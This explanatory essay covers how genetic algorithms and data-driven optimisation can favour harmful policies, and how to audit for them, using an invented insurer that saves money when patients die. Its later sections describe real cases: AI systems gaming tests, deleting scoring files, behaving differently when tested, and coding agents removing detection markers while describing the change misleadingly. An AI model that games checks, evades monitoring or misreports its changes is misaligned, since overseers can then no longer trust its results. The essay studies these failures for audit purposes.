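# How genetic algorithms and automated optimisation find harmful policies, and how to audit for them

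## Background: searching for a policy by its score alone

A computer can choose a policy by trying many candidates, scoring each one and keeping those that score best. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each case, such as which treatments a health insurer pays for. The score that the search is set up to raise or lower is called its objective. Genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, work this way, and so do several methods that use past data to estimate which policy would score best. None of these methods needs to represent why the best policy does well.

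In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an automated search to lower its total payouts, and the search selects a policy that denies a certain treatment. Payouts fall, mostly because patients die sooner without the treatment and stop making claims. Nobody made death part of the objective, and the results do not report it.

The deaths are a side effect, a consequence of the policy that the objective counts as neither good nor bad. They also produce the savings, because the denial causes earlier deaths, which lead to fewer claims and therefore lower payouts. A harmful path is a chain of causes like this one, in which a policy harms someone and that harm improves the policy's score.

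Many side effects do not contribute to the score. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses the example of a robot that knocks over an expensive vase on the way to its destination. The robot would have scored just as well if someone had moved the vase aside beforehand. The insurer, by contrast, would have lost most of its saving if the patients had lived.

### How a genetic algorithm works

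The computer scientist John Holland developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) illustrates their steps with an example small enough to work through by hand.

The programmer first encodes each candidate as a string of symbols. Here the strings have three binary digits, and the program draws a starting population of three at random: 010, 101 and 000. The program then scores each string with a fitness function, as the objective is called in a genetic algorithm. In this example the function counts how many digits match 111, so the three strings score 1, 2 and 0.

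Selection then picks parents, and strings with better scores are more likely to be chosen. One common scheme takes each string's shortfall from the top score of 3 (here 2, 1 and 3), turns each shortfall s into 1/(1+s), and divides each result by the sum of all three. The strings get chances of about 31%, 46% and 23%. Even the worst string may become a parent, which keeps some variety in the population.

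Crossover cuts two parents at a random point and swaps the tails. Cutting 010 and 101 after the first digit gives 001 and 110. Mutation then alters a few symbols at random. If it flips the last digit of 110, the result is 111, which gets a perfect score. The program scores the new generation and repeats the process, usually for a number of rounds the programmer fixed in advance.

An insurer could encode a policy the same way, with a 1 for each treatment it pays for and a 0 for each one it refuses, and use total payouts as the score. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Holland lists business profitability, game payoff and error rate as possible measures of fitness.

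Selection uses only the scores. Crossover and mutation cut and flip parts of the strings at random without using the scores, though in some recent systems a language model proposes the changes. The fitness function may contain a detailed simulation of causes and effects, but it outputs only a number. Even if someone knew why a string scored well, the program would have no way to use that information. Holland presents this as a strength, since researchers can breed programs that solve problems "even when no person can fully understand their structure".

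Holland's analysis also explains how a single clause of a policy can spread. The number of strings that share a pattern, such as a 0 in the seventh place, grows from one generation to the next at a rate proportional to their estimated average fitness. So if policies that refuse treatment seven score better than the rest, for whatever reason, the refusal takes over the population. Crossover can break up a pattern whose digits lie far apart, but it can't split a single digit, so a flat refusal to pay for one treatment is about the easiest pattern for a genetic algorithm to preserve.

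### Choosing a policy by inference from data

A genetic algorithm has to score many policies, and an insurer cannot try thousands of them on real patients. The alternative is inference-based optimisation, which means using data to estimate which policy will score best, without a causal account of why. Its main forms are surrogate models, Bayesian optimisation and policy learning from past records, and in practice they overlap.

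A surrogate model is a model fitted to past data that predicts a policy's score, so that nobody has to try the policy in reality. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, give the usual recipe. Take N past designs x₁, …, x_N with known scores y₁, …, y_N, and fit a neural network f to them by making the average squared error, (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², as small as possible. Then treat f as if it were the real objective and climb it. From the current design x, move to x + η∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and η sets the length of the step. After a fixed number of steps, the design you have reached is the answer. (A policy made of yes-or-no decisions has no smooth slope to climb, but a genetic algorithm can do the searching instead.)

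The surrogate estimates only the score, and its accuracy depends on the data near the design being scored. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the past data as limited and potentially biased. A search makes this problem worse because it favours the designs with the highest predicted scores, and those may be exactly the designs whose scores the surrogate gets wrong. Kim and colleagues call this "objective hacking". According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), researchers have proposed many remedies, including surrogates that give cautious predictions for designs far from the data.

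These remedies do not protect the insurer's patients. Even if the surrogate forecasts exactly how much the insurer will save by denying the treatment, that figure correctly includes the effect of the deaths without making it visible.

Bayesian optimisation tries candidates for real, but as few as possible. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it when trials are so slow or expensive that at most a few hundred can be run, and when each candidate is described by fewer than about 20 numbers. An insurer might use it to tune a few approval thresholds.

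The method begins with a few scattered trials and fits a statistical model to the results, nearly always a Gaussian process. For every untried candidate x, the model gives a best guess of the score, μ(x), and a standard deviation, σ(x), so that the true score should lie within μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) with probability 95%. The model assumes that candidates close to each other tend to have similar scores. The program then uses a second formula, the acquisition function, to choose what to try next. The most common one, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far. It favours candidates with a high predicted score or high uncertainty. The program tries the candidate with the highest expected improvement, updates the model and repeats.

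Bayesian optimisation tracks uncertainty only about the score. Frazier calls the objective a "black box", meaning that it lacks any known structure, such as linearity, that would make the search easier. The model may assign a high probability to a threshold of 0.7 costing less than one of 0.6, yet contain no information about what happens to the patients between those thresholds. Because the trials run in the real world, any harm begins during the search.

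Policy learning from past records works with individual decisions instead of whole policies. Each record holds a context (such as a patient's age and diagnosis), the action someone took, and the outcome. The program estimates the outcome of every action in every context, and the policy picks the action with the best estimate.

It estimates an association, which may mislead. If doctors give a treatment mainly to the sickest patients, who cost the most anyway, the treatment will be associated with high costs in the records even if it saves money. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here the severity of the illness, influences both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians can correct for severity if the records contain it.

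But removing the confounding would only show how much denying the treatment lowers payouts. Even a flawless randomised trial, if it measured only payouts, could show that denial saves money without recording that the savings came from patients dying.

### A search run against a learned predictor

In the spring of 2020, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues used evolutionary search to look for good schedules of COVID-19 restrictions, such as school closures and limits on gatherings (*From Prediction to Prescription*, 2020). Since nobody could test thousands of schedules on real countries, they first fitted a predictor to past data and then evolved policies, using the predictor to score them.

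The predictor was a neural network that took a country's case growth and restrictions over the last 21 days and predicted the factor by which new cases would grow the next day. By feeding each prediction back in as input, the team could forecast as far ahead as they liked. The growth factor had the form (1 − g)h, where h was the growth without restrictions and g, between 0 and 1, was the effect of the restrictions. The team built in one piece of causal knowledge by requiring that g never fall when a restriction became stricter, and the network learned the rest from the data. In a two-week test in May 2020, on the 20 countries with the most cases, the forecasts of new cases were off by 42% on average, compared with 64% for the best of four standard methods.

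The network learned to predict confirmed cases, which are not the same as infections. For instance, it picked up that France and Spain report far fewer cases at weekends. Miikkulainen and colleagues acknowledge that such models "do not explain how the given outcomes are produced".

The policies were neural networks too. Each took in recent case data and set a strictness level for each of eight kinds of restriction. Nobody knew the right answers, so the team could not train these networks on examples and instead evolved their numerical weights. Each generation had 250 candidates, with parents chosen from the top 20%. Running 110 generations took about 72 hours on one machine.

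The search minimised both the predicted number of new cases and total stringency, which is the sum of the eight levels and stands in for economic cost. Both were averages over 20 countries and over the search's horizon of 180 days (the period over which the objective adds up results). No single policy minimised both, so the search returned a range of policies, called a Pareto front, in which having fewer cases requires more restrictions.

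Neither number includes deaths. The team preferred case counts because they are larger and smoother, though it acknowledged that people generally consider death counts more reliable. It also did not measure economic cost or give separate weight to lost schooling and lost jobs. On its scale, closing every school counts as 3 points and closing the borders completely counts as 4, whatever the effect on the country. The team left deaths, and indicators such as unemployment, to future work.

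The evolved policies kept schools and workplaces under restriction long after lifting other measures. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020), a later account of the same search, sensibly attributes this to the long hours people spend together indoors there. But that explanation came from people who had already seen the policies. Some policies also opened and closed workplaces in alternate weeks. The researchers took this as a hint to open workplaces part-time. They may well be right, but a quirk of the predictor could produce the same pattern, and the search would have rewarded it equally.

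For Italy in March 2020, the predictor forecast far fewer cases under lockdown than the country had. The team suggests this may be because Italians did not yet follow the rules strictly or because the population was older. The predictor's forecasts were least certain for policies that lifted nearly all restrictions, since few countries had done so yet.

This was a proof of concept that no government used to make decisions, and nothing suggests that its policies scored better by causing harm. However, the predictor treated people who had already been ill as immune, so early infections reduced later ones. Letting the disease spread did not improve the score over 180 days, because the early cases also counted, and the predicted total rose sharply when every restriction was lifted. An objective that counted only cases in the final month might have favoured letting the disease spread early.

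### A circuit that works for unknown reasons

An older experiment shows most clearly that a search can succeed even when people don't understand what it has found. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search used a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had no clock or outside components to time the signal. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

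A string of 1,800 bits described each of the 50 circuits in the population. To test each circuit, the computer configured the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input to its output. The last stray errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, after two to three weeks of running time. Thompson was busy with another project for most of that time.

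To learn how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed its cells at constant values one after another and found that only 32 mattered. Several of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. They had to be affecting neighbouring cells by some route other than the wires, and Thompson suggested the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later probing of the chip ruled out most of the candidate explanations but did not identify the core of the timing mechanism.

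Thompson had selected the circuits for their overall behaviour "and on no other criterion", so the search used whatever physical properties of that piece of silicon helped, including ones that a human designer would have taken care to exclude. As a result, the circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved but began to falter outside it, and its score dropped by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. Its original score did not reflect either weakness.

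### Gaming a measurement, and achieving the result by harmful means

The tone detector worked, but some competing circuits only appeared to detect tones. These circuits passed the input straight through to the output, which made them useless, but they still received a score because the measuring electronics responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search got stuck on them, and Thompson had to adjust two constants in the scoring formula so that such circuits scored nothing.

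A search can score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. Lehman recalls an early attempt to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. The score rewarded forward motion, and the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Reward hacking still happens with newer methods. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. In many of them, a system gamed its training signal or broke a constraint that its developers had thought firm. One of the paper's illustrations is a household robot that has to minimise visible clutter and could do so by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

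The insurer's search did lower payouts, as it was meant to, and an independent recount would confirm it. This matters to auditors because the usual remedy for a gamed measurement is a better measurement, such as looking inside the cabinets. Measuring the insurer's payouts more carefully would only make the policy look more soundly established. Auditors find the problem when they measure something the objective left out.

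The insurer's case also falls between the standard categories. Lehman treats side effects as collateral damage on the way to a goal that the system does reach, and reward hacking as a high score without the goal. The insurer's search reaches its goal, so it isn't reward hacking by that definition, and the deaths aren't side effects, because the saving depends on them. The case would count as reward hacking if we added that the insurer wanted savings only from cheaper care. But the classification would then depend on a wish that nobody wrote down, and the same policy, with the same deaths, would count as a success at a company that didn't care where its savings came from.

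## A worked example: lower payouts through earlier deaths

This example uses invented numbers to make the insurer's case easier to judge. They don't describe any real drug or company.

Suppose that every year, an illness kills 10% of the members who have it. A drug costing $3,000 a year cuts the death rate to 4%. It also keeps people out of hospital, so a treated member costs the insurer $23,000 a year, including the drug, compared with $24,000 for an untreated member. The insurer pays at the start of each year, and the deaths come at the end. So for each year a member lives, refusing the drug costs the insurer $1,000 more than paying for it.

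The expected total cost for one member over T years is c(1 + s + s² + … + s^(T−1)), where c is the yearly cost and s is the share of members who survive each year. With the drug, c is $23,000 and s is 0.96. Without it, c is $24,000 and s is 0.90.

| Horizon | Drug covered | Drug denied | Effect of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $23,000 | $24,000 | costs $1,000 more |
| 2 years | $45,080 | $45,600 | costs $520 more |
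| 3 years | $66,277 | $65,040 | saves $1,237 |
| 4 years | $86,626 | $82,536 | saves $4,090 |
| 5 years | $106,161 | $98,282 | saves $7,878 |
| 10 years | $192,721 | $156,317 | saves $36,404 |

In the first year, denying treatment costs the insurer more because no members have died yet and each untreated member costs more than a treated one. At the start of the second year, the insurer pays for 90 of every 100 untreated members, compared with 96 of every 100 treated members, so its total cost for the untreated group is already lower. The savings make up for the first-year loss in the third year. By the end of year five, 4,095 of every 10,000 untreated members have died, compared with 1,846 of every 10,000 treated members, a difference of 2,249 deaths.

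The saving comes entirely from those deaths. If denial left the death rate at 4%, it would cost more at every horizon.

A search that scores policies over one or two years would keep the drug, and a search that scores them over three or more would drop it. The longer horizon therefore favours the policy that harms patients, even though lengthening the horizon is a natural way to count the late benefits of preventive care.

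With the other figures unchanged, denial saves money over five years as long as more than about 6.1% of untreated members die each year, so the result does not depend on a death rate as high as 10%. Denial would also increase five-year profit, even though members stop paying premiums when they die, as long as the insurer collected less than about $15,100 a year for each of these members.

### One generation of the search

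To show how a genetic algorithm would handle the drug, this example adds two more treatments for the insurer to decide on, each used by a separate group of members. One is a scan that makes no difference to anyone's health. Members who get it cost the insurer $50,000 over five years, and would cost $48,000 without it. The other is a check-up that prevents more expensive care. Members who get it also cost $50,000 over five years, but would cost $54,000 without it. Neither treatment affects how long members live.

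A policy is now a string of three digits, for the drug, the scan and the check-up in that order, with 1 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse". The score is the five-year payout for three members, one from each group, and lower is better. Say the program starts with these four policies:

| Policy | Refuses | Five-year payout |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | nothing | $206,161 |
| 110 | the check-up | $210,161 |
| 101 | the scan | $204,161 |
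| 011 | the drug | $198,282 |

The program keeps the two cheapest policies, 011 and 101, as parents. It cuts both after the first digit and swaps the tails, which gives 001 and 111. The new population is the parents and their two children, and half of its policies refuse the drug, up from a quarter. One of the children, 001, refuses both the drug and the scan and costs $196,282, the lowest payout of the eight possible policies.

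In the next round the two cheapest policies are 001 and 011. Both exclude the drug, so their children will too unless a mutation restores it. A policy with that mutation would cost $7,878 more than an otherwise identical one that excluded the drug.

Refusing the scan is a sensible way to save money, but refusing the drug kills people. The program treats both only as digits that lower the total, and the drug's digit lowers it almost four times as much. If the score had covered only two years, 011 would have cost $520 more than 111, the parents would have been 101 and 111, and the drug refusal would have disappeared after one generation.

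### What the manager would read

A report on the drug decision would probably give the totals. For 10,000 members with the illness, five-year payouts fall from $1.06 billion to $983 million, a saving of 7.4%.

A report that listed drug spending separately from other care would be more misleading. Over five years, spending on the drug falls by $13,847 per member, to zero, while spending on all other care rises by $5,969. Each year of treatment costs $3,000 and prevents $4,000 of other care, but spending on other care rises by so little because many of the people who would have needed it have died. A manager who reads only the two spending figures will conclude that the drug was poor value, because dropping it saved more than it added to other spending.

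The figures in the report are accurate, but it omits the number of members still alive and therefore the 2,249 extra deaths. Even dividing the total cost by the months of cover would have raised a question, because the cost per member per month rises from about $1,917 to $2,000. If the total falls while the monthly cost per member rises, the insurer is paying for fewer months. Deaths are not the only possible cause, since members moving to another insurer would produce the same pattern.

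### A theorem about what an objective leaves out

In this example, as in many real problems, the objective leaves out something people care about, and cutting back on that thing improves the score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about problems with both features.

The model describes the state of the world by L attributes, such as wealth, health or leisure. People prefer more of each, and a function U(s) gives the true value of a state s. The objective also increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases whenever any attribute increases. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimiser keeps changing the state until the objective approaches its highest feasible value, or raises the objective without limit if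 no such value exists.

The first theorem is that if this process settles on some state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above that value, lowering it a little would reduce C, and the slack would allow a small rise in an attribute that the objective includes. The objective could then still improve, so the process would not have settled.

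Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and value the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can fall below zero, the best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly.

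The floor may be tolerable, so ending there is not always a disaster. The second theorem shows when the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose that for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact (roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u). Then for any u, however low, a low enough floor under any one missing attribute guarantees that optimisation will eventually push true value down to u or below. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee. Given some technical assumptions, the condition is met, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.

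*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that C rises with every attribute. This means that giving up some of one good thing always makes room for more of another, which is a very strong assumption. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, complained in the posted reviews that the assumption was "doing a lot of work" without much discussion.

The insurer shows how much hangs on this. Treat money saved and years lived as the two attributes. Over two years, shortening lives frees no money, the assumption is false, and a search for savings leaves the patients alone. Over three years or more the assumption holds, at least for this choice, and survival drops as far as the available policies can push it. With a single drug to refuse, that is a 10% death rate. A search with more treatments to refuse might find a lower floor. (The fit is loose in any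 case, since the theorem assumes that states vary continuously and the insurer is choosing between two policies.)

### Russell's point about extreme values

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had put the idea informally in a 2014 reply to Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

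Optimisers often push unconstrained variables to extremes, but only when doing so improves the score. For example, the colour of the insurer's envelopes is also unconstrained, and a search for lower payouts won't push it in any direction because it has no effect on payouts.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether the claim holds when the target is modest. A factory system told to make as many widgets as possible gains from controlling everything around it, while one told to make 15 might just do its job. But if the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected value is −(E(v) − 15)² minus the variance of v. Once the average is right, the system can still improve its score by making the output unnaturally steady, which again rewards control over its surroundings. The risk to the insurer's members from a modest target is simpler. If a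 manager asked for a saving of only 5%, denying the drug would deliver it.

### Where the theorem falls short

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the conclusion is broadly right but the compactness condition is wrong. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses an example with two goods, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Maximising x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. For someone who started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. For someone who started with 2 of each, it rises slightly from 4, because y can fall no further than 0. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it does not by itself determine whether optimisation leaves people worse off than before.

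The condition is also too strict, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Surely a bad objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires some attribute missing from the objective to be above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor to be worse than today. It does not require compactness or very low floors. When it holds, the first theorem implies that thorough optimisation makes things worse than they are now. I find this condition much easier to apply to the insurer. Members who currently get the drug have a 96% chance of surviving each year, and anyone who thinks a $7,878 saving cannot make up for lowering that chance to 90% accepts the condition for this choice.

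The theorems have two limits under either condition. They describe where optimisation ends up but not how soon, so a search stopped early may do no harm. They also assume that the objective never changes, whereas people can revise it or switch the search off. Neth regards stopping when things get worse as a plausible remedy in public policy, but someone has to notice that things are getting worse, which is hard when the manager's report shows a 7.4% improvement.

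Adding the missing attribute to the objective may not prevent harmful results. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied objectives that count everything people care about but weigh it differently. They defined the frontier as the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people consider some state on the frontier very bad, there is an objective that rises with every attribute and still leads to that state. In one example, a restaurant system values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

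Denial saves the insurer about $35,000 for each additional death by the end of year five, so an optimiser would still select it if the objective included a penalty of $20,000 per death. Cross and colleagues prove only that such badly weighted objectives exist. They do not estimate how likely anyone is to write one, but in this example setting the penalty too low would be an easy mistake.

Other work treats the gap between the objective and the real goal as random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that pushing the objective higher does little damage if the gap is normally distributed. If very large gaps are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution), the highest-scoring options tend to be worse for the goal. The insurer's problem can arise without a thick tail because its gap is systematic, with earlier deaths lowering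 payouts every time.

### Would a real search find such a rule?

Real payouts are noisy, most treatments do not prevent many deaths, budgets run for a year, and members change insurers. Each of these can protect patients to some degree, so the problem may matter less in practice.

The rule is at least easy to find. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that most known reward hacking has been benign. They prove that, under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and catastrophe takes great competence. They have in mind agents that would need skill to do serious damage. A coding agent on an energy grid, for example, has to write changes good enough for people to accept. An insurer already has the power to refuse treatment, so harming patients takes no such skill. A single digit in the rule determines whether it refuses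 the drug, and about half of a random starting population will refuse it.

The scarcity of such cases in published evolutionary searches is also weak evidence. Lehman notes that researchers in the field nearly always use sparse simulated worlds that contain only what the task requires. These worlds usually include nobody who could be harmed.

Medical costs vary so much between people that small comparisons are noisy. Suppose five-year payouts have a standard deviation of $100,000 per member, and the insurer compares a group that gets the drug with one that doesn't. With 100 members in each group, the treated group will look cheaper by luck about 29% of the time. With 1,000 in each, this happens about 4% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. Even with 100 in each, about seven comparisons in ten favour denying the drug, so a search that makes many comparisons can still move towards denial.

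Evolutionary searches tolerate errors of this kind well. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple versions can cope even when a constant fraction of scores is wrong, provided they never score the same candidate twice. If such a search accepts a candidate because its score is too good, a candidate whose true score is that good is usually close by, and the search soon finds it. Scoring the current candidate again creates a second kind of error, in which a good candidate gets a bad score by chance and a worse candidate replaces it.

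Larger populations also help algorithms tolerate wrong scores. For strings of n digits, most earlier analyses of simple algorithms had shown that they could handle about one wrong score every n/log(n) rounds. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that moderate populations can handle many more without slowing down. In experiments by Ivanova, Antipov and Doerr (2023), reported in *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise*, an algorithm that uses crossover was in many situations even more robust than a simpler one without it.

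These results come from standard test problems with random errors. A surrogate model that overestimates the cost of denial will do so every time, and neither a larger population nor more rounds will correct it. That error would protect patients, but a model can just as easily underestimate the cost, which would favour the harmful policy.

The sceptic has a good case when deaths are rare. If both death rates were ten times lower, at 0.4% a year with the drug and 1% without, denial would cost $3,540 more over five years and would not save money until year 16. A search with a five-year horizon is therefore fairly unlikely to choose denial for cheap drugs that prevent a few deaths and some hospital stays.

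Deaths can also be common among a drug's users and still have little effect on the insurer's total. If these patients account for 1% of all payouts, refusing the drug lowers the total by only 0.07%. That would be hard to detect by trying policies on live members, because of random differences between groups of people. Scoring every policy on the same simulator or the same fixed model removes those differences, so a search can detect any consistent gain.

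**Short horizons.** A one-year budget protects the patients only if it covers the first year after the change. In the second year, the insurer pays $21,600 for each original member without the drug and $22,080 with it. If analysts let each policy settle in and then score it on a single later year, the search will select denial, even though its horizon is nominally one year.

**Members who leave.** An insurer saves nothing from the death of someone who has already moved to a competitor. Fang, Frean and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018*, followed 3.0 million people and found that about one in five left their insurer each year. If a fifth of the surviving members in the example leave at the end of each year, whether or not they get the drug, the five-year saving from denial shrinks from $7,878 to about $3,521,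 but it still appears in year three. The saving would be somewhat larger if the calculation included people who come back, as about one in three leavers in the study did within five years. Fang and colleagues concluded that insurers can benefit from investing in members' long-term health. That is true where better health lowers total costs, but in this example returning members make it more expensive for the insurer to keep patients alive.

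Turnover is faster in some markets. *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California’s Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollees* (Wolf, Slosar and Menashe, 2022) found a median stay of 14 months among 5.4 million people who bought cover through the state's marketplace. If half of the surviving members left every 14 months, denial would save nothing until year four and only about $632, or 1.3%, over five years. Noise could easily hide a difference that small. But the calculation assumes that patients leave at the same rate under both policies. Some patients refused the drug would presumably look for an insurer that pays for it, and each one who left would lower the first insurer's payouts further.

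## Documented cases of searches that gained from what their score left out

The insurer is a made-up example, but researchers have recorded many real searches that scored well because of something their objective left out. In most of them, the high score was false and nobody was hurt. A few produced a genuine gain at someone else's expense, as the insurer's search does.

### Evolutionary search

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. One concerns GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning repair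 made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

In another program-repair experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

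In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the search, then checked the physics simulator and found that forces too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. A violent enough stop therefore counted as no force at all. The score did include harm to the pilot, but the search still gained from that harm because the simulator measured extreme forces wrongly.

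Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, is the most difficult case for auditors because the organisms evolved to behave differently when tested. Ofria wanted to block any mutation that made them copy faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, so organisms that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test.

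Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. That helped, but some organisms began randomly skipping the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. This required no foresight, because the test removed every fast copier that behaved the same way everywhere, so only fast copiers whose behaviour varied could survive. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing organisms that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

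### A story about a starving crew

The case closest to the insurer's is unverified hearsay. An online commenter recalls a professor's account of working at NASA, where a team used a genetic algorithm to ration food, water and electricity among three crew members on a simulated long space flight. The score was the number of days at least one of them stayed alive. It rose from 300 to 375 days, then jumped to about 900. The winning plan withheld food and water from two of the crew from the start and saved the supplies for the third. When the team changed the score so that all three had to survive, the best result fell to about 350 days.

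The comment gives no names, date or publication. Its numbers are plausible, since supplies that last three people 375 days would last one person up to 1,125, but someone inventing the story could have done the same calculation. It is safest to treat the story as a second thought experiment.

### The same pattern in other methods

Dharna and colleagues include several cases from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, teams of agents earned reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Because some enemies' shields grow back, the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. A hospital scored on treatments given rather than patients cured would have a similar incentive.

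Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks as a surrogate model of the game Doom, then evolved a controller inside it. The controller scored highly, partly because it moved in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. Those movements worked only in the surrogate, in situations far from its training data, so the policy would have failed in the real game.

A stronger search can find loopholes that weaker ones missed, so a clean record with older algorithms doesn't show that a score has none. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with extra rewards based on a language model's assessments of progress in the game, and it succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed. When they examined its play, they found that it stayed on the first level,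 where it hunted for a yellow mold and ate it. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code recorded a success.

In the case with the most at stake, a team trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a real fusion reactor. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it relied on coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and using them this way put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again in case something broke. The team took those coils away from the controller, retrained it and still got good results.

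People who knew the machine recognised the problem. As with the insurer, measuring the score more carefully would not have revealed it. But the strain was a by-product, like the robot's broken vase, because the plasma would have been just as stable with sturdier coils.

### When a language model proposes the changes

When a language model proposes the changes, the candidates are usually pieces of code. One such system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, has found new mathematical results. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also found where the computer's memory held the correct answer for checking, and altered it to make the answer easier to match. This resembles the deleted-files case from years earlier, in which the mutations came from a very different source.

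*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. The agents rewrite their own code, and the system tests each new version and adds the working ones to an archive of possible parents. In one experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool use as plain text. It might write that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

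To detect imaginary tool calls, the agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent's final score was its average over three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imaginary calls. If it avoided them entirely, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model.

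The search ran for 150 rounds. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. Its code no longer inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check had nothing to detect. Anyone who chose the top scorer would have chosen the wrong agent. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see them.

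A comment in the altered code described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. Such descriptions can mislead automated reviewers too. In a system covered by Dharna and colleagues, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second sorted them by the skills they required. The first began adding comments that listed skills the puzzles did not require, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

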